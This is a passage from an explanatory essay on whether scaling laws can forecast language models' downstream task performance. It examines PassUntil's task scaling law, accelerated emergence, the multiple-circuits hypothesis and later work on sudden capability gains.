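Success on three tasks shows little about how many other tasks are predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier experiment and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as validation loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped abruptly, was noisy or showed no trend.

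Whether a trend appeared depended on the experimental setup as well as the task. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the scores of one research group's models rose and fell while another's followed a clean trend, although the groups used some of the same training data. The first group had offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one experiment seemed to show no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

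This is a serious warning, but 39% is not an estimate of how often PassUntil's law would work. Lourie and colleagues studied how loss relates to ordinary test scores, while PassUntil's law relates model size to finely measured success rates. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, none of the 46 tasks required a model to generate its answer. Many of them are multiple-choice, a format PassUntil excludes.

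Some failures may come from poorly tuned small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, they could not recover a law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings. Hu and colleagues adjusted the batch size for each model but used the same maximum learning rate throughout. Their smallest model has 36 million parameters, close to the range where poor tuning can obscure a law, although the loss in their series did follow one.

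Another response to these failures is to predict scores without assuming a formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), a different group from PassUntil's, did this in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* by training a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs. After seeing the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. Logistic curves, a standard formula for this purpose, had an error of 3.56 points even when given the model's true future loss.

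That comparison favours learned forecasts for ordinary test scores, but they don't replace PassUntil. The network needs data from the start of the run it is forecasting, whereas the task scaling law needs only smaller models. An error of two percentage points is also several times the 2.4B model's success rate on Emoji Movie or Date Understanding.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, avoid sampling. They feed an expert's written solution through the model and record, for example, how often the expert's next token is among the model's top choices. Forecasts from these measures had about half the error of existing alternatives over an 18-fold range of compute. Like PassUntil's use of loss on the reference answer, this method works even for a model that never finishes a solution.

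### Training after pretraining

The task scaling law expresses the success rate as a function of model size, N, which makes sense only if every model goes through the same training. The models in both series had only been pretrained to predict text. Developers now usually train a model further, often with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. This can raise the success rate without changing N.

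If further training raised the 2.4B model's success rate on problem 20 from 0.016 to 0.5, matching that gain through size alone would take a model about 110 times larger, with roughly 275 billion parameters, based on the constants fitted above.

Patel and colleagues provide some evidence that pretraining measures are a poor guide to models after further training. They ranked 18 reasoning models by loss on ordinary web text. The models came from six families and had six recipes for later training. The rank correlation with scores on hard reasoning tests was only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order. A combination of the measures they computed on expert solutions had a correlation of 0.81. The models also differed in size and pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

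Researchers could give every small model in a series the same later training and fit the law again. But small models might respond to that training differently from large ones, and each stage adds settings to tune. Lourie and colleagues argue that these tuning difficulties compound across the stages of training when researchers fit laws for task performance.

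## Tasks that improve faster than the law allows

The forecasts for HumanEval, Emoji Movie and Date Understanding assume that the exponent α is the same at every model size. Hu and colleagues also found tasks on which α seems to increase with model size, so a straight line fitted to the small models' results would underestimate a large model's performance.

### Three shapes of curve

PassUntil sorts tasks by plotting F = log(-log PU) against log N, where PU is the success rate and N is the model size. F falls as the success rate rises, from about 1.9 at a success rate of 0.001 to 0.8 at 0.1 and -0.4 at 0.5. The effective α at a given model size is the steepness of the fall there.

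| Shape of F against log N | Effective α as models grow | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Stays the same | Follows the task scaling law |
| Convex (flattening) | Falls | Slower than the law |
| Concave (steepening) | Rises | Faster than the law: accelerated emergence |

On an ordinary plot of success rate against model size, all three look similar because success stays near zero and then climbs. Taking the double logarithm separates them, but only if the small models have nonzero scores.

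### The in-context learning experiment

The concave curves come from BIG-Bench's "unnatural in-context learning" tasks, which test whether a model can pick up an odd pattern from examples in its prompt. In the Dates task, the examples turn 2015-10-22 into !10!22!2015!, and the model has to convert a new date the same way. In other tasks, the model has to copy or reverse a list of letters.

Hu and colleagues used eight of these tasks, with 20 questions each, four examples in every prompt and a cap of 100,000 answers per question. They recomputed the results on 100 random resamples of the data, a method called bootstrapping, to see how much they varied. Five of the eight curves were concave. Three lacked one or two points because the smallest models never succeeded.

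The plots are less uniform than that count reflects. One curve that they class as concave shows inverse scaling (larger models did worse), and another looks slightly convex. Including the missing points could also make a curve look less concave. If a model fails 2 million times (20 questions at the cap), its average success rate is probably below 0.0000015, which puts F above about 2.6 and would add a high point at the left end of the curve.

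Hu and colleagues fitted these curves after measuring every model, rather than holding out the largest one and forecasting how well it would do. They acknowledge that they are still far from predicting performance on such tasks.

### Why extra steps slow improvement down

A popular explanation for emergent abilities is that hard tasks take several steps, all of which must go right. Hu and colleagues proved that this cannot produce a concave curve if each step obeys the task scaling law:

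1. Suppose step i succeeds with probability exp(-c_i N^(-α_i)) when the earlier steps are right.
2. The answer passes only if every step succeeds, so the probabilities multiply and -log PU is the sum of the terms c_i N^(-α_i).
3. The effective α of the whole task is then a weighted average of the steps' exponents, and each step's weight is its share of that sum.
4. As N grows, the terms with large exponents shrink fastest. The weight moves to the steps that improve slowly, so the average exponent falls and the curve flattens.

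The second derivative of F with respect to log N is the weighted variance of the exponents, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if all the steps improve at the same speed.

A convex curve can still look like a breakthrough on an ordinary plot. Take a task with two steps, one with c = 10 and α = 0.6 and the other with c = 6 and α = 0.4, and measure N in arbitrary units:

| N | Success rate | Effective α |
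|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 21% | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 58% | 0.46 |

A 100-question test would show roughly 0, 1, 21 and 58 correct answers, even though the effective α falls throughout.

The October 2023 preprint describes this theorem as refuting the multi-step explanation. That is true only if "emergence" means a concave curve. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo were explaining why scores jump on ordinary plots, and the theorem is compatible with their account. The theorem also does not cover tasks whose individual steps accelerate.

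### The multiple circuits hypothesis

A circuit is an internal mechanism that a network uses to compute its output. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several circuits for the same task, each improving with size according to its own version of the law, and that an answer passes if any one of them can solve the problem. They call this "majority voting", but their formula takes the success rate of the best circuit:

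F = min_i (log c_i - α_i log N)

Each circuit contributes a straight line, and F equals the lowest line at each point. When a steeper line crosses below a shallower one, F switches to it, so F is always concave.

Suppose circuit A has c = 6 and α = 0.1, while circuit B has c = 10 and α = 0.6:

| N | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 8% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 53% |

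B overtakes A at a size of about 2.8. Someone who fitted the law to models below that size would forecast success rates of 0.9% at N = 10 and 2.3% at N = 100, but the true rates are 8% and 53%. More sampling would not improve the forecast, because under this formula B does not affect the score until it is the better circuit. Even if both circuits produced passing answers, B would account for only about 1 in 56 passes at N = 1.

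The idea comes from research on grokking, in which a network memorises its training data, fails on new examples, and much later in training starts to get them right. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. The generalising circuit takes longer to learn but is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally confident outputs with smaller parameters. Training usually includes a penalty on large parameters, which gradually shifts the network to the generalising circuit.

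Varma and colleagues derived new predictions from this theory and confirmed them. A memorising circuit has to store every additional example, so it is efficient only when the dataset is small. They therefore predicted, for example, that a network that had already learned to generalise would go back to memorising if they continued training it on a small enough dataset, and it did.

This is good evidence about grokking, but it does not easily apply to PassUntil. Grokking happens during training, while accelerated emergence appears across models of different sizes. Hu and colleagues' explanation also requires a weaker circuit that sometimes solves the test questions, and a memorising circuit does badly on new examples.

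Some of the same researchers later delayed the emergence of an ability in small networks. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer models to add numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). When they mixed in a second task that required only memorisation, accuracy on unseen sums stayed near zero until the models were about 1,570 times larger than the size needed when training on addition alone. Competition for a network's capacity can therefore delay an ability considerably. However, the researchers inferred which circuit a model was using from its accuracy on unseen sums and did not look for the circuits inside it.

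### How much the fitted curves show

Hu and colleagues report that a two-circuit curve fits the in-context learning results better than the task scaling law does. We should expect a closer fit, because the curve has four parameters, the law has only two, and there are at most seven points to fit. Many other bending curves would probably fit about as well.

The fitted curve also differs from the one in the theorem in that it blends the two circuits' lines, giving the better circuit more weight. This blend is concave only while the circuits' values of -log PU are within a factor of about 11 of each other, and is slightly convex outside that range. The inverse scaling is another problem for the theorem, because the best circuit cannot get worse if every circuit improves with size.

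Nobody identified either circuit in the models. Hu and colleagues call their own validation "superficial" and leave open whether the mechanism exists.

The same bend could arise without competing circuits if a task's questions vary in difficulty, because their average can curve even when every question follows the law. Hu and colleagues used only the dataset-level fit for these tasks, reasoning that each task tests a single skill and its questions might not vary in difficulty.

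When the questions share the same α, this matters mainly at high success rates. With one question at c = 2 and another at c = 20, F is convex until the average success rate reaches about a third, then concave. If α differs between questions, F can become concave at much lower success rates. Suppose one question in a two-question test follows circuit A's numbers and the other follows circuit B's. The average success rate is 0.03% at N = 0.1, 0.13% at N = 1, 4.5% at N = 10 and 28% at N = 100. The effective α rises from 0.09 to 0.33 to 0.38 over these three steps, which would count as accelerated emergence even though neither question shows it on its own.

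This formula resembles the circuits formula because, when success is rare, most passes come from whichever question the model solves most often, so averaging over questions is much like taking the best circuit. A dataset-level curve cannot distinguish the two explanations, but plotting each question separately, as Hu and colleagues did for HumanEval, could do so without new models.

Later work confirms that questions within one test can improve very differently. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 answers per question from a series of small models and grouped questions whose success rates changed with size in similar ways. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, success rates followed clearly different curves from group to group. They fitted each group separately, excluded the groups they could not extrapolate, and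 used the rest to estimate the score on the full test. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the average error across eight benchmarks was 1.55%.

That is a much larger model than PassUntil's, and the method needs far fewer samples. But it forecasts questions on which the small models show no progress only indirectly, by assuming that scores on them will keep a regular relationship to scores on the predictable questions. That assumption would fail if an ability appeared in only one of the two groups.

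On multiple-choice tests, an average can hide progress altogether. Suppose that as models grow, their score rises from 25% to 35% on the easy half of a test but falls from 25% to 15% on the hard half, because they start to choose tempting wrong answers. The overall score stays at 25%, the same as guessing. Once the score on the hard half stops falling, the overall score begins to climb, with no sudden change in either half.

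### Later evidence of sudden gains

Du and colleagues compared pre-training loss with scores on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks at different points in the training of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were the exam-style tests MMLU and C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K.

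The threshold on the exam-style tests remained when Du and colleagues used a continuous measure, the probability of the correct option. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but it was no better than the 0.75 a model would get by giving all four options equal probability. Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training data and tokenizer, since both affect the loss.

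All-or-nothing scoring does not easily explain the exam results. The GSM8K results are weaker evidence, because exact-match scores near zero may only mean that the test was too coarse to detect small success rates. When Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues sampled many answers per GSM8K problem, they could fit a smooth law to the success rates of Pythia models. PassUntil cannot settle the question for MMLU or C-Eval, because it excludes multiple-choice tests.

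Chance differences between training runs also cause jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that small models differing only in random seed split into successes and failures under exact-match scoring. The two clusters remained when they switched to a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so exact-match scoring alone had not caused the split.

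They also found clusters in larger models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models, made 80 versions of each, and retrained them on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, the half-billion-parameter versions split into a group scoring near 0%, which had not learned the answer format, and a group scoring 25% or above. All the 1.5-billion-parameter versions scored around chance or better.

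This is a problem for the concave curves, because Hu and colleagues trained only one model of each size in a series. A lucky run at one of the larger sizes would steepen the curve. Bootstrapping would not reveal this, since it resamples results from the same models.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when it acquires an ability. It uses simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated string, and ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between consecutive checkpoints. Larger models learned the tasks earlier on average, but the timing varied from run to run.

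At the jump, some attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, stopped spreading their attention almost evenly and focused on the relevant tokens. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint from before the jump. This recovered most of the improvement, which shows that the patterns helped cause the ability.

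The multiple circuits hypothesis lacks this kind of evidence, and the tasks resemble the list-copying task in Hu and colleagues' experiment. But the jumps occurred during training, and most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so an apparent jump could have been a steep but continuous rise. If the timing of the jumps varies between runs, average success could also grow smoothly with model size.

### What this means for the mirage argument

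PassUntil's straight-line results support the view that many jumps come from measurement. Emoji Movie is a standard example of an emergent ability, but when measured with enough samples, its success rate grew smoothly and Hu and colleagues could forecast it. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) extends this argument to models that always choose their most probable token, a setting that PassUntil does not cover. It reports that the chance of the correct token ranking among a model's top choices also follows a power law, so long answers again show an apparent jump. Its formula has the same form as the task scaling law, so it cannot explain a concave curve.

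If the concave curves are real, they support the view that some abilities are emergent. As circuits A and B show, an ability can improve smoothly and still be emergent in the sense of Wei and colleagues, because extrapolating from small models fails to predict its performance in larger ones.

Hu and colleagues changed how they described this result. Their preprint tested four of the in-context learning tasks and described all four curves as strictly concave. It stated that "emergent abilities do exist" and defined them by the concave curve, so Emoji Movie, whose curve is straight, would no longer count as emergent. The ICLR version, with eight tasks, uses the narrower term "accelerated emergence" and says only that multiple circuits might be responsible. The newer wording fits the evidence better, because the experiment examined the shape of a few curves, not whether emergent abilities exist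 in general.

They also warn that, if the hypothesis is right, a dangerous ability could grow much faster than forecast. A curve fitted to the early stages of improvement may describe only a weak circuit, and a stronger, unknown one could take over in a larger model.

How serious this is depends on what causes the bend. If it comes from averaging across questions, fitting each question separately should largely remove the error. If it comes from circuits, forecasters would have to find the stronger circuit before it affects the score. Baherwani and colleagues' method cannot yet do that, because they identified the important attention heads from a later checkpoint that already had the ability.
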